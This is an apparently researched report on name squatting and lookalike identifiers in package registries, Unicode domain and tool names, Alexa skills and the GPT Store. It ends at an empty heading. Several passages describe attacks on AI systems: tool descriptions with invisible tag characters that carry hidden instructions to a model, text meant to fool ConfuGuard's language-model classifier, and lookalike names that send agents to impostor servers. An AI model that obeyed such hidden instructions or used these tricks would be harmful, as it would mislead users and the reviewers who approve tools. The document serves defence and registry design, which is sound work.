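In *ConfuGuard*, Jiang, Çakar and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce false alarms by examining more than a package's name. They started with packages that Neupane and colleagues' rules had flagged but that nobody had identified as malware. Of 601 such packages, they judged 464 (77%) harmless. They suspected that the other 137 came from attackers who planned to add malware after gaining users. Of 240 npm squats known to contain malware, 32 had been clean for at least five days before the malware was added.

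Their system, ConfuGuard, first selects the names to protect, which for npm, PyPI and RubyGems are those of packages with at least 5,000 downloads a week. It then looks for names within two edits of a protected name, and for names with a similar embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that names with related parts get similar lists. Two embeddings count as similar if their cosine similarity is at least 0.93, where 1 means the lists point in the same direction. Comparing embeddings lets ConfuGuard connect names such as `meta-llama` and `facebook-llama`, which are many edits apart. The search found 99% of 1,239 known attacks.

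ConfuGuard keeps the two closest matches for each suspect and checks for signs that the resemblance is innocent. It counts a shared maintainer, a different purpose, regular updates and full documentation in a package's favour, and a description copied from the popular package against it. A large language model answers the questions that require reading, such as whether two packages do different things. ConfuGuard combines the answers into a risk score, and human analysts examine the packages that still look suspicious. ConfuGuard takes 6.8 seconds per package on average, compared with 0.12 seconds for Neupane and colleagues' tool, which checks only names.

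Jiang and colleagues report that the filter cut false positives from 77% to 13%, but the two percentages measure different things. The 77% is the share of alarms that were false. The 13% is the 72 harmless packages that ConfuGuard still flagged divided by 543, a total that seems to include the 391 harmless packages it had correctly cleared. ConfuGuard also flagged 80 of the suspected attacks in waiting, so 72 of its 152 alarms were false, or 47%, which is still clearly better than 77%. However, the filter also dismissed 56 of the suspected attacks and 57 of the 443 confirmed ones that still had usable metadata.

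Results from commercial use were less encouraging. Analysts at a security company reviewed 1,561 packages that ConfuGuard flagged while the team was still refining it, and rejected 1,260 (81%) as false alarms. Another 63 (4%) contained malware. Most of the rest were suspected of being set up for later attacks, which is hard to confirm, and Jiang and colleagues attribute much of the false-alarm rate to this difficulty. A further 37,266 flagged packages had not yet been reviewed.

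Attackers can also work around the filter by updating a package often, writing thorough documentation, or including text designed to make the language model classify the package as safe. One of ConfuGuard's rules would even help `quillbank-mcp-server`. The rule treats a difference of more than 30% in length as a sign that two names are unrelated, and this name has 20 characters against 13 in `quillbank-mcp`. The rule is only one part of the score, but it favours the kind of squat that the registries' own checks let through.

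### Blocking, warning or reviewing afterwards

A false alarm harms an honest author if the registry blocks the name. The owner of a PyPI project called `nomad-tools` wanted to rename it `nomadtools`, the name of the command it installs, but PyPI refused because the new name was too similar to the owner's existing project (*Pypi rename package to similar name without dash*). In *PyPI – Package name "too similar" to an existing project*, the developer of a small search utility says PyPI refused the name `multisearch` without identifying the project it clashed with. An attacker whose chosen name is blocked loses very little, because any other misleading name would work.

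Broader rules would create more such cases. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a registry could run TypoGard on every upload and refuse whatever it flags. In their data, 12,073 npm packages (about 1% of the registry) matched one of the six changes, while their list of known npm squats had 259 names. Refusing all the matches would have blocked dozens of ordinary packages for every known squat.

Warnings at installation leave the name available and let the user decide. When users proposed this for pip in the Python forum thread *Typo squatting on PyPI*, others objected that maintainers would have to deal with complaints from people whose innocent packages were flagged, and that many developers now use other installers, which would each need the same feature. People also stop reading warnings that are usually wrong. If a local MCP server's settings include `-y`, the user might never see a question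 like TypoGard's.

Reviewing names after publication, as crates.io does, avoids inconveniencing authors and users, but a package stays available until someone reviews it. The registry also needs a policy on lookalikes that contain nothing harmful. In the same forum thread, users had reported PyPI packages such as `nuumpy` and `panadas` because their owners could add malware at any time. A PyPI administrator asked them not to report such packages as malware, arguing that the owner of any package could do the same and that PyPI has to judge projects by what they are today. Copying another project's description is different, because it is clear evidence of impersonation.

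That argument is right about what an owner could do, but it leaves out who installs the package. People install `nuumpy` by mistake when they want `numpy`, so unlike an ordinary new package, it gets victims without any effort from its owner. The administrator still has a practical point, since volunteers would have to judge thousands of such names by guessing at intentions.

On this evidence, the best arrangement is to block a name only when simplifying it makes it identical to an existing one, as in PyPI's third step, and to send looser matches to reviewers. Authors can understand a narrow rule and work around it if the registry tells them which name theirs matched and lets owners claim variants of their own names. Warnings are most useful for packages that reviewers have not yet checked.

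### Disputes over names

Similarity checks do nothing about names that are already registered, so registries also need a way to settle competing claims. PyPI's rules, set out in PEP 541, allow it to transfer a project as abandoned if the owner can't be reached, the project has had no releases for a year and its home page shows no activity. PyPI's staff examine each request, which takes time. On the PyPI blog, the registry's first support specialist described an "ever growing backlog" of these and account recovery requests.

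npm does not accept inactivity as a reason. Under npm's *Dispute Resolution* policy, a company or project can ask for a name that is misleading or that people could confuse with its own, and trademark claims go through a separate process. npm may refuse even a valid claim if handing over the name would endanger existing users. Their projects already refer to that name, so they could start receiving the new owner's code without having chosen it. The two registries are weighing the same risk differently: PyPI's policy frees up useful names, and npm's protects people who still depend on old ones.

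npm also forbids squatting, which it defines for packages as holding a name for something with "no genuine function". It doesn't search for such packages, so the rightful user of a name has to notice the problem and complain. The definition wouldn't cover a lookalike that works, such as `loadsh`, though a complaint about confusion might.

crates.io mostly stays out of disputes. In 2018 its team decided to keep a first-come, first-served system in which a name changes hands only if the owner agrees, although the team may help to contact an inactive owner. Rust Blog's *Update on the October 15, 2018 incident on crates.io* (2018) gives the reasons. If the registry required packages to have content, squatters would add random content, and if it required updates, they would publish updates. Judging each case individually would lead to mistakes and regular controversy.

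A company whose name a stranger has taken will find all three dispute systems slow compared with an attack, because a malicious package can do its damage in days. Registries remove malware through a separate, faster process, so dispute policies matter more for lookalikes that are harmless so far.

### A prediction for agent tool registries

When a registry or researcher flags tools in an agent tool registry because their names resemble others, fewer than one in ten of the flagged tools will turn out to be malicious.

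Honest MCP servers share words such as "mcp" and "server" in their names, so unrelated tools look alike to any similarity measure that takes name length into account. For example, a `git` server would work with source code and a `gis` server with maps. `git` and `gis` differ in one character out of three, but `git-mcp-server` and `gis-mcp-server` differ in only one out of fourteen.

A checker that ignores common words such as `mcp` and `server` would reduce both `quillbank-mcp` and `quillbank-mcp-server` to `quillbank`, along with the name of every legitimate tool that an independent developer writes for Quillbank's customers. Several developers may publish servers for the same popular service, and a descriptive name for any of them has to include the name of that service. Telling these servers apart from impostors requires knowing who published each one, which can't be determined from the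 name alone.

Figures from package registries also support this prediction. Malware accounted for 1.9% of the alarms at crates.io and 4% of those that ConfuGuard's analysts reviewed. In both cases, attacks were rare among the names checked. The prediction could fail in a registry with many malicious names. If 5,000 of the 50,000 names in the earlier example were malicious lookalikes, the same checker would raise 4,500 true alarms and 900 false ones, so 83% of its alarms would be correct.

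## Unicode lookalike characters in domain, package and tool names

Two names can look identical on screen but be different to a computer. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character in the world's writing systems, contains many near-identical pairs, such as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а". Edit distance counts replacing one with the other as one ordinary substitution, even though a reader sees no difference.

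Gabrilovich and Gontmakher described this trick in *The Homograph Attack* in 2002, when internet standards bodies were preparing to allow domain names in national alphabets. To show that it worked, they registered a copy of `microsoft.com` with a Russian "с" and Russian "о"s. Such an address is awkward to type, but they pointed out that people mostly click links. In one of their scenarios, an attacker breaks into popular websites and replaces their links to a bank with links to a lookalike site, which passes all traffic on to the real bank and records the passwords. Customers who bookmarked the lookalike could keep using it for years. A tool identifier carries the same risk when users copy it from a web page into a settings file instead of typing it.

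### Lookalike web addresses

The domain name system uses ASCII, a set of 128 characters that includes unaccented Latin letters, digits and common punctuation. A domain name with other characters is an internationalised domain name (IDN), and software converts it to ASCII with an encoding called Punycode. For example, `facébook.com` becomes `xn--facbook-dya.com`. Browsers can display either form.

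Gabrilovich and Gontmakher had suggested banning or highlighting names that mix alphabets, and browsers adopted a version of this. Firefox and Chrome show the Punycode form of a name that mixes scripts (writing systems) such as Latin and Cyrillic, but display a mixture of Latin letters and Chinese characters normally, according to *ShamFinder* (Suzuki, Chiba and colleagues, 2019). The rule misses imitations written in a single script. The security enthusiast Xudong Zheng demonstrated this in April 2017 by registering an imitation of `apple.com` written entirely in Cyrillic. Chrome, Firefox and Opera already had protections against lookalike domains but did not flag this one, according to Malwarebytes' *Out of character* (2017).

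To measure how common lookalike domains were, Suzuki and colleagues collected 141.2 million `.com` names in May 2019, of which 955,512 (0.67%) were internationalized domain names (IDNs), and compared the IDNs with the 10,000 most popular `.com` sites. They counted two characters as lookalikes if their images, drawn at 32 by 32 pixels, differed by at most four pixels. People rated how confusing sample pairs were on a five-point scale. Pairs that differed by four pixels were rated fairly confusing, with an average of 3.57, while those that differed by five pixels averaged 2.57.

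The team found 3,280 lookalikes using both its own list of similar characters and Unicode's, but only 436 using Unicode's alone. Much of that gap comes from accented letters, which the team's list often matches with plain ones and Unicode's generally does not. The larger set also includes legitimate names. The second most visited lookalike was `döviz.com`, a web portal whose name is the ordinary Turkish word for foreign currency.

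Most of the 3,280 lookalikes were probably not attacks. Of the 1,647 that responded to a connection, 693 were for sale or showed only advertising, and 178 redirected to the sites they resembled, whose owners had registered them as a precaution. The largest of three blacklists contained 242 of the 3,280, or 7%. Still, a single phishing site imitating `gmail.com` accounted for 615,447 address lookups in a sample of internet traffic. The most imitated site was `myetherwallet.com`, with 170 lookalikes against 114 for `google.com`. This cryptocurrency service ranked only about 7,400th, so a checker that protects only the most famous names would have missed its lookalikes.

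### Comparing names by their skeletons

Unicode publishes a method for finding lookalikes, which the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), also known as Unicode Technical Standard 39, sets out in full. It reduces each name to a "skeleton" and treats two names as confusable if their skeletons are identical. For names written from left to right, the steps are:

1. Decompose the characters, so that "é" becomes a plain "e" followed by a separate accent.
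2. Drop ignorable characters, which normally have no visible form of their own.
3. Replace each character by its prototype, the character or sequence that represents everything similar to it. A character with no entry in Unicode's data stays as it is.
4. Decompose again, in case a prototype can itself be split.
5. Compare the results.

For example, `quillbаnk-mcp` imitates `quillbank-mcp` by using a Cyrillic "а". The first two steps change neither name. The third replaces the Cyrillic "а" with a Latin "a", and replaces the "m" in both names with its prototype, the two-letter sequence "rn". Both skeletons are therefore `quillbank-rncp`, so the names match. This string is only for comparison and is not meant to be displayed.

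The method also works on names written entirely in ASCII. Unicode maps the digit 1 to a lower-case "l", as a worked example in the current version of the standard shows, so `1odash` and `lodash` both have the skeleton `lodash`. One software library's copy of the data lists "rn" as the lookalike for "m", according to a bug report by michaelbutler. That entry would catch `nurnpy` as an imitation of `numpy`, which PyPI's substitution of l, i and o would miss. PyPI's rule handles zeros better, because Unicode maps the digit 0 to a capital "O". `l0dash` therefore has the skeleton `lOdash`, which a case-sensitive comparison would not match to `lodash`. A registry can fix this by converting the finished skeletons to lower case.

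Decomposition preserves accents, so `facébook` doesn't match `facebook`, even though a hurried reader might confuse them. The Unicode Consortium notes that such confusion depends on the reader, and people who use accented letters every day are much less likely to overlook one.

The data file behind the third step, `confusables.txt`, covers about 6,565 characters, according to paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. The file is incomplete, and in *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt* (2026), paultendo used image comparison to find hundreds more candidates. The closest match was a rare letter used in transcribing inscriptions, almost indistinguishable from "l" in one font. Many of the top-ranked candidates belong to scripts that few computers have fonts for, so their ranking is weak evidence that attackers could use them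 in practice.

A registry also has to keep its stored skeletons up to date, because the data can change between Unicode versions and skeletons computed with different versions may not match. Applying other clean-up rules first can also cause missed matches. NFKC, a standard way of converting variant characters to ordinary ones, turns the old long "ſ" into "s", while `confusables.txt` turns it into "f", so software that applies NFKC first will never compare "ſ" with "f".

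### Mixed scripts and whole-script lookalikes

Checking which scripts a name uses takes less computation than comparing it with every other name. The Unicode Consortium defines levels of restriction for this check, from ASCII only, through a single script, to almost any mixture. The single-script level requires all letters to come from one writing system but allows digits and hyphens with any script. It therefore rejects `quillbаnk`, which mixes Latin and Cyrillic letters, but accepts `qui1lbank`, where the digit 1 replaces an l.

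Lookalike names written entirely in another script can also escape detection, because they don't mix scripts. For example, the Cyrillic letters "ѕсоре" look like the English word "scope". Only some names can be imitated this way. Every letter of "scope" has a close Cyrillic lookalike, but "quillbank" would be hard to write convincingly in Cyrillic alone.

Comparing a new name's skeleton with those of names already in the registry is more useful than flagging every name that has a possible lookalike in another script, because a name that nobody has registered can't be impersonated. The Unicode Consortium warns that the broader check would flag many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic names. A checker can also use context. In the Consortium's example, a Cyrillic lookalike of "circle" would be unremarkable in an address ending in the Russian `.рф` but suspicious in one ending in `.com`.

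Legitimate tool names can mix scripts in ways that domain names usually don't, which complicates script checks. A Russian developer might reasonably call a weather server `погода-mcp`, using the Russian word for weather and the usual ending. That name fails both the single-script test and the looser levels that allow Latin to mix with most other scripts, because those levels exclude Cyrillic and Greek. The Chinese equivalent, `天气-mcp`, passes because the standard treats Chinese characters with Latin letters as one writing system. If a registry exempted the ending "mcp" to allow the Russian name, it would also allow `ѕсоре-mcp`, which spells a lookalike of "scope" in Cyrillic letters.

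### Which fields accept other characters

Most registries keep Unicode lookalikes out of install names by accepting only ASCII. npm requires new names to be lower-case and URL-safe, which leaves letters, digits, dots, hyphens and underscores. According to the Model Context Protocol project's publishing guide, names in the official MCP Registry must take the form `io.github.username/*` or use a reversed domain name, such as `com.example/*`.

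| Field | Characters allowed | Cyrillic "а" possible? |
|---|---|---|
| npm package name | Lower-case ASCII letters, digits, `.`, `-`, `_`, with an optional `@scope/` | No |
| PyPI project name | ASCII letters, digits, `.`, `-`, `_` | No |
| crates.io crate name | ASCII letters, digits, `-`, `_` | No |
| Official MCP Registry name | ASCII letters, digits, `.`, `-`, `_` and one slash | No |
| ClawHub slug | Lower-case ASCII letters, digits, `-` | No |
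| MCP tool name | ASCII letters, digits, `.`, `-`, `_`, as a recommendation | Yes, unless the host or model provider refuses it |
| ClawHub display name | Free text | Yes |
| Titles, descriptions and instructions | Free text | Yes |

Of these identifiers, MCP tool names are the least protected against lookalike characters. The November 2025 version of the MCP specification lists the characters that tool names "should" use, so a server can use others without breaking the protocol. Several model providers reject tool names with characters outside the list, and a host that works with those providers has to refuse or rename such tools. The protection therefore depends on the combination of host and provider.

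Names restricted to ASCII can still contain lookalike characters. Requiring lower case as well blocks `jeIlyfish`, which has a capital "I", but allows `1odash` and `nurnpy`. MCP Registry names can contain capitals, so someone could open the GitHub account `quiIlbank`, with a capital "I" as its fourth letter, and publish under `io.github.quiIlbank`.

Lookalike domains can also enter the official registry. The owner of an internationalized domain name can prove control of it like any other domain owner, but the registry name would have to use Punycode, as in `com.xn--facbook-dya/payments`. That looks strange enough to deter people, unless an application converts it back to Unicode.

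Remote servers are vulnerable in a less obvious way, because users connect to them by web address, and that address may contain any letter that domain names allow. Browser developers have spent years refining when to show Punycode, but a settings file or terminal shows whatever the user pasted. A guide that gave a lookalike domain's address could therefore direct an agent to the wrong server even if the server's slug were plain ASCII.

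Glama's *Official MCP Registry Server.json Requirements*, a copy of the official rules for the file that describes a server, covers proof of ownership, permitted package registries and extra metadata, but includes no check on the characters in a description. Publishers may also attach up to 4,096 bytes of their own metadata, enough for roughly a thousand invisible characters at four bytes each. Whether text in either field reaches a model depends on the application that reads the entry.

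### What people see and what models receive

A language model receives text as tokens, which are numbered fragments, rather than as visible shapes, and a Cyrillic "а" produces different tokens from a Latin "a". The model therefore has information that a person looking at the screen lacks, but it may not use it. Models regularly interpret misspelled words correctly, so a model could treat `quillbаnk`, spelled with a Cyrillic "а", as the familiar company.

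If the model copies a lookalike name exactly, the request goes to the impostor, but if it writes the usual Latin spelling, the request goes to the genuine tool or to whoever else holds that name. An ordinary program can reliably tell the two names apart by comparing their Unicode code points, which is a better check than asking the model whether a name looks right.

Unicode includes "tag" characters that correspond to the ASCII characters but are normally invisible. Someone can use them to hide a sentence in a tool's description. A person reviewing the tool sees a harmless summary, while the model may also receive the hidden sentence. Li and Gao's experiments showed that instructions in a description can make a model misuse other tools. Hiding the instructions keeps even a careful user from noticing them before approving the tool, but a host can prevent the attack by stripping invisible characters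 before the text reaches the model.

The same characters can mislead software without changing what people see. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes how attackers took this technique from attacks on AI models and used it to disguise words from email filters. The Hacker News' *Phishing Campaign Sends Millions of Emails Using Invisible Unicode to Evade Filters* (2026) reports that the campaign sent up to 2.37 million emails on a weekday. The senders inserted invisible characters into financial words, so the words looked normal to recipients but reached the filter broken up.

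A tool registry that searches display names for protected brands could fail in the same way. An invisible character in the middle of "Quillbank" would prevent an exact match without changing what users see. The second step of the skeleton method would remove the character and restore the match, so the method is worth applying to display names even in registries whose slugs are ASCII.

### GlassWorm and invisible code

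GlassWorm, malware that spread through code editor extensions in October 2025, is the best-documented recent use of invisible characters in a software registry. The attackers encoded the malicious code as characters that editors and review tools did not display, and a short piece of visible code decoded and ran it. Koi Security, which discovered the attack, reported that the malware stole developers' credentials for npm, GitHub and the extension marketplace Open VSX, and that the attackers used these to infect more packages and extensions.

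iTnews' *Hidden "Glassworm" malware spreads through infected VS Code extensions* counts seven extensions compromised on Open VSX on 17 October, with more than 10,700 downloads. Veracode's *GlassWorm* gives at least 35,800 compromised installations. The higher figure may include extensions found later, since Koi Security's list grew to 13 on Open VSX and one on Microsoft's own marketplace. Open VSX responded by scanning extensions when developers publish them, according to Techzine.

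All 14 identifiers on Koi Security's list are plain ASCII. Koi reports that the attackers mainly took over the accounts of genuine developers, so users received the malware under names they had good reason to trust. The extension on Microsoft's marketplace, `cline-ai-main.cline-ai-agent`, instead had a name that resembles that of Cline, a coding agent, with words added. This is limited evidence of what attackers would choose if they could use any character, because Microsoft's publishing tool for these extensions accepts only ASCII identifiers.

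The attacks continued in 2026 and reached agents' tools. *Glassworm Is Back* (Makari, 2026) traces the technique to npm packages found in March 2025 and reports a new wave a year later. A search found at least 151 affected GitHub repositories, and others had already been deleted. Five versions of an npm package for an MCP server, `@iflow-mcp/watercrawl-watercrawl-mcp`, contained the same kind of hidden code. Plausible bug fixes and documentation edits surrounded the malicious code, which made a quick review even less likely to catch it. In October 2026, *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders* (Boychenko, 2026) reported two more malicious editor themes linked to GlassWorm, with thousands of installations.

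Name checks would not have detected the hidden code. Scanning for long runs of invisible characters is much easier, because ordinary source code has little need for them.

### The cost of ASCII-only names

An ASCII-only rule barely affects English speakers but burdens everyone else. Gabrilovich and Gontmakher had good reason to dislike internationalised names, but still called their benefits indisputable. There is also real demand for these names, and in Suzuki and colleagues' data, about two-thirds of the internationalised domain names under `.com` were in Chinese, Korean or Japanese.

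An ASCII-only rule keeps Unicode lookalikes out of names, but it creates another source of confusion for publishers who write in non-Latin scripts. They have to translate their names or spell them in Latin letters, and both lose information. Chinese words with different characters and meanings can have the same Latin spelling once the tone marks are removed. Russian names have several accepted Latin spellings, so a company called Щукин could appear as `shchukin`, `schukin` or `shukin`, and an attacker can register any spelling the company hasn't registered.

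Domain registries have tried less restrictive rules. Japan's `.jp` accepts Japanese characters and unaccented Latin letters but no accented ones, which rules out a name like `ácm.jp`. Lookalikes are still possible because the Chinese character 工 and the Japanese syllable エ are nearly identical and both are legitimate in Japanese. Other rules let the first registration block its variants. ICANN's *Root Zone LGR for script* (2022), which governs Latin-script names at the top level of the domain system, applies this rule to nearly all the variants it defines. Publishers can then use their own scripts, and later applicants can't register the lookalikes.

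Blocking variants works well when experts have prepared lists for each script and the registry applies them consistently. A young tool registry is unlikely to do that work, and its slugs must also work in commands, file names and web addresses. ASCII slugs are therefore the sensible choice, as long as publishers can use any script in the display name and the registry shows the slug and publisher next to that name. Developers in every country already use ASCII names on npm and PyPI, so this adds little burden.

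Display names need less strict rules. Removing every invisible character would damage text in some languages. Persian, for example, uses one to separate letters that would otherwise join. The Unicode Consortium gives two Persian phrases, meaning "names of" and "a letter", that differ only by this character. Its standard describes the contexts in which such characters are legitimate, and a registry could accept them only in those contexts. There is much less reason to allow tag characters in a tool's title.

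### A prediction about free-text fields

Fewer than one in a hundred malicious tools in agent tool registries will have a non-ASCII character in the slug. When attackers use Unicode lookalikes or invisible text, they will mostly put them in free-text fields (display names, descriptions and instructions). These predictions exclude hidden characters in a tool's code, as in GlassWorm, and ASCII tricks such as `1odash`.

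The prediction about slugs is close to certain to hold for any registry that enforces an ASCII rule, so it mainly tests whether registries enforce one. The prediction about free text could easily fail for lack of cases, because an impostor can usually just write "Quillbank" in ordinary letters as the display name. A Cyrillic "а" becomes useful only once a registry starts refusing copied names. Invisible instructions are already useful because they let a publisher address the model without alerting the person who approves the tool, so they are more likely than lookalike letters to appear first.

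## Squatting in the Alexa skill store and the GPT Store

On npm and PyPI, a wrong name usually starts with a person who mistypes or misreads it. The store for Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, was among the first in which software could also get the name wrong, because users asked for an app aloud and speech-recognition software worked out which name they had said.

Alexa skills are apps, unrelated to the folders of instructions, also called skills, that agents load today. Each one is a web service on its developer's server. The developer registers an invocation name, the phrase that opens the skill, which can differ from its title in the store. When someone says "Alexa, ask Lyft for a ride", Amazon's servers turn the recording into text, find the matching skill and send it the request. Alexa then reads out the reply. Until April 2017, Amazon required users to enable a skill before using it,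 according to *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa* (Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2018). That step was the user's best chance to notice a wrong name.

### Speech-recognition errors that repeat

An attacker can exploit a recognition error only if it is predictable, because the attacker must know which wrong word to register as a skill name. To find out how regular Alexa's errors were, Kumar and colleagues built a skill that returned the text Alexa had produced. They sent it recordings of 188 single words by 60 speakers from six regions of the United States. They sent each recording 50 times because Alexa sometimes transcribed the same one differently. Of the 572,319 transcriptions, 68.9% were correct.

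For each word, the team measured how often the transcription was wrong and what share of the errors were the most common one. Both figures were above 50% for 24 words (13%). Eight of these had homophones, such as "sail" and "sale". Ten differed from their most common error by a single speech sound, as "wet" does from "what". Some words were hard to recognise but not useful to an attacker, because the errors varied too much. Alexa never transcribed "unadvised" correctly, for example, but it produced 147 different errors.

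The team then tested the attack in Amazon's private developer environment. They used half of the speakers to find common errors and the other half to make requests. For each of 27 words, they created one skill named after the word and another named after its usual error. The wrong skill opened at least once for 25 of the words, and more than half the time for 18. The results varied widely:

| Skill requested | Skill named after the error | Requests that opened the wrong skill |
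|---|---|---|
| Coal | Call | 100% |
| Sail | Sale | 95.0% |
| Luck | Lock | 81.9% |
| Dime | Time | 65.2% |
| Bean | Been | 17.8% |
| Boil | Boyle | 0% |

The last row is surprising, because Alexa had transcribed "boil" wrongly every time in the earlier test, nearly always as "Boyle". The team found no clear explanation. Errors in transcribing single words evidently predict only imperfectly which skill will open.

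An attacker can predict some of Alexa's errors without recordings of every target name. If Alexa turns "luck" into "lock", it may also turn "duck" into "dock". Kumar and colleagues used such patterns to predict errors for 12,869 new words, and 3,606 of the predictions (28%) were correct. Some errors also depended on the speaker, which would let an attacker target a particular group. Alexa sent 98% of women's requests for the skill Rip to the skill Rap, compared with 67% of requests overall.

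### Names that extend another name

Alexa could also open the wrong skill after transcribing every word correctly. Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2019) found in *Dangerous Skills* that Alexa and Google Assistant looked for the longest registered name that matched the request. "Open sleep sounds please" would open the skill `sleep sounds` until someone registered `sleep sounds please`. This is a spoken form of affix-squatting, and the added word does not make the name any less plausible, since users say it themselves. When the team asked Amazon Echo owners for examples of their commands, half used "please" at least once.

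The team tested added words on ten skills from each store. Alexa opened the skill with the longer name all ten times when the added word was "please", "the" or "app", and seven times when it was "my". Of these words, only "app" worked on Google Assistant. But Google Assistant opened the wrong skill every time when the researchers used the same-sounding spellings "plese" for "please" and "mai" for "my".

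To test whether real users would make such mistakes, the researchers published four harmless skills that imitated `sleep sounds`, the invocation name of the most reviewed skill in the Alexa store. They also published a control called `incredible fast sleep`, which users were unlikely to open by accident. Over three weeks, `sleep sounds please` had 325 users and the control had 200. These counts are weak evidence, since two of the imitations had fewer users than the control. The users' behavior is more convincing. Users of `sleep sounds please` quit without playing anything an average of 0.73 times each, compared with 0.11 for the control. More than a fifth of the requests that the imitations couldn't handle were for sounds that only the popular skill offered.

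A skill opened by mistake could then impersonate others, an attack that Zhang and colleagues call voice masquerading. While a skill was running, Alexa passed it nearly everything the user said, including "stop" and requests to open a different skill. If the user asked for a bank's skill, a malicious skill could pretend to be the bank. It could also say "Goodbye" and then play silence, which kept the session open for at least 102 seconds while the user thought it had ended. The researchers' own skills received 52 requests to switch skills and 485 to stop, which the researchers did not exploit.

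### Why a wrong name is worth registering

Recognition errors do little harm by themselves. Zhang and colleagues noticed that Alexa still opened the right skill after getting its name slightly wrong, provided nobody had registered the wrong version. In their example, Alexa always transcribes "capital one" as "captain one". If someone else published a skill called `captain one`, requests from the bank's customers could go to that skill instead.

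For an attacker, a predictable software error has two advantages over a human typo. Everyone uses the same software, so one registration can catch many people who said the name correctly. The attacker can also measure the error in private before registering anything, as Kumar and colleagues did in a single day. Attackers have the same opportunity today if a language model keeps writing a tool identifier wrong in the same way.

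Users' slips of the tongue can also be predictable. *SkillFence* (2022) describes attacks that rely on common ones, such as asking for "the truth bank skill" instead of "the true bank skill".

Checks on spelling are a poor defence against names that sound alike. Zhang and colleagues instead wrote each name as a series of speech sounds and measured the edit distance between the two series. Exchanging sounds that often replace each other cost less than exchanging unrelated ones:

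cost of an exchange = 1 − (times the two sounds replace each other ÷ total occurrences of both)

The counts came from 9,181 pairs of alternative pronunciations in a dictionary. If two sounds occurred 200 times in total and replaced each other 30 times, the weight for substituting one for the other would be 1 − 30/200 = 0.85.

The team searched 19,670 Alexa skills for names that were spelled differently but sounded identical, including versions with common extra words such as "please". It found 531 skills with at least one such competitor. One skill had the invocation name `me a dog fact`, which makes sense only as a way to catch people who say "tell me a dog fact" when they want the popular skill `dog fact`.

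### Duplicate names and false publishers on Alexa

Attackers on Alexa often didn't need a speech recognition error, because Amazon let developers reuse an existing invocation name. Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, collected 90,194 different skills from seven national stores in January 2020. In the US store, 9,948 of 58,725 skills (17%) shared their invocation name with at least one other. Eighty-one skills had the name `space facts`.

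Amazon did not publish how Alexa chose between skills with the same name. Lentzsch and colleagues tested 50 pairs of such skills, and their results imply that Alexa opened the one with more ratings in 40 pairs. That doesn't prove that Alexa chooses by ratings, since a skill it opens more often will also collect more ratings. The team then published two of its own skills under one name, about ten days apart. Alexa opened the newer one, which asked users what country they lived in, and kept opening it after twelve volunteers rated the older one.

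The publisher's name was no more reliable. The researchers opened developer accounts as "Microsoft", "Samsung", "Ring" and "Withings", and Amazon approved skills from all four. It stopped only their attempt to publish as "Philips". On one page, Amazon linked the false "Ring" name to the real company's products. A user who trusted the name might have entered a Ring password when the skill asked to connect to an account. Amazon could have prevented this by checking who owns a company name before displaying it.

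Amazon's review also covered only part of each skill. Developers had to resubmit a skill if they changed its voice commands, but they could change the code on their own servers at any time. The researchers got a trip planner approved and then changed it to ask for the user's phone number. They had already registered the command for receiving a number before the review, but the version Amazon reviewed never triggered it.

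Lentzsch and colleagues found no systematic abuse, despite the many openings for it. They identified 85 pairs of skills with confusingly similar names, and in some pairs one developer had registered both versions to catch more requests. When they tried 36 such pairs, Alexa usually opened the skill with the correctly spelled name, such as `snake facts` rather than `snek facts`. The researchers suggest that Amazon may have introduced protections after the earlier studies. Outsiders can't inspect code on a developer's server, so the researchers could have missed a skill that quietly misused information.

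### Copied apps in the GPT Store

OpenAI's GPT Store offers GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people customise with their own instructions and files, usually without programming. A person normally picks a GPT from a list, so software influences the choice less than it does on Alexa. But several GPTs can have the same name, and copying one can be as simple as copying its text.

Xie, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *LLM App Squatting and Cloning*, studied 785,129 apps from the GPT Store and five similar stores. They wrote a program that can alter a name in 14 ways, such as changing its punctuation, adding an emoji, reordering its parts or adding a word, as in "Canva Pro". They ran it on the names of 1,000 leading GPTs and searched for apps with the resulting names.

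The paper gives the number of matches as 5,187 in one place and 5,834 in another. About three-quarters of the larger total came from reordering a name or adding a word. Another 7,119 apps had exactly the same name as a leading GPT. But many of these names are ordinary descriptions that an honest developer could have chosen, such as "Prompt Engineer", which had 214 duplicates, and "Translator", which had 154. After the team removed very common names, 2,871 apps remained with altered versions of the names of 654 GPTs. The paper counts 3,509 squatting apps across all six stores.

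To find clones, Xie and colleagues compared the apps' descriptions and instructions. They found 8,765 apps whose description was identical to another app's and 1,058 with identical instructions. They also looked for instructions that differed in at most 5% of their characters, and for instructions with nearly the same meaning in different words. In all, the paper reports 9,575 clones.

The abstract describes 18.7% of the squatting apps and 4.9% of the clones as malicious and mentions malware and phishing, but the detailed results are much milder and include no case of malware. Of the 347 squatting apps inspected, 65 broke usage policies. About 57 of those encouraged sexual, violent or illegal content, 7 encouraged users to break the rules, and 1 linked to an unknown website. Of the 370 clones, 18 broke the rules, including 3 that made fraudulent promises. An app that produces forbidden content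 may deserve removal, but its name wasn't necessarily meant to deceive anyone. The paper also doesn't report how often ordinary apps break the same rules, so we can't conclude from the 18.7% that squatting apps are worse.

Of the 3,509 squatting apps, 674 had more than 1,000 conversations, and the most used had nearly 13 million. These figures don't measure harm, since a copy of a useful app may work as well as the original.

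### The stores since then

OpenAI is now retiring GPTs. By August 2026, people with personal accounts could no longer create or publish them, according to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs* and a forum post that quotes it. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* sets 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date for affected business workspaces, though some have until 11 February 2027. The company is helping creators move to plugins, which combine instructions, files and connected apps.

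ChatGPT also gained a directory of apps built on MCP in late 2025. eWeek's *ChatGPT Just Became an App Store* (2025) explains that ChatGPT can start an app when the user names it or when the model judges that it would help. Software therefore again has some influence over which app runs, as it did on Alexa. *SkillFence* reports that Alexa still enabled skills automatically in 2022.

### What to expect in agent tool registries

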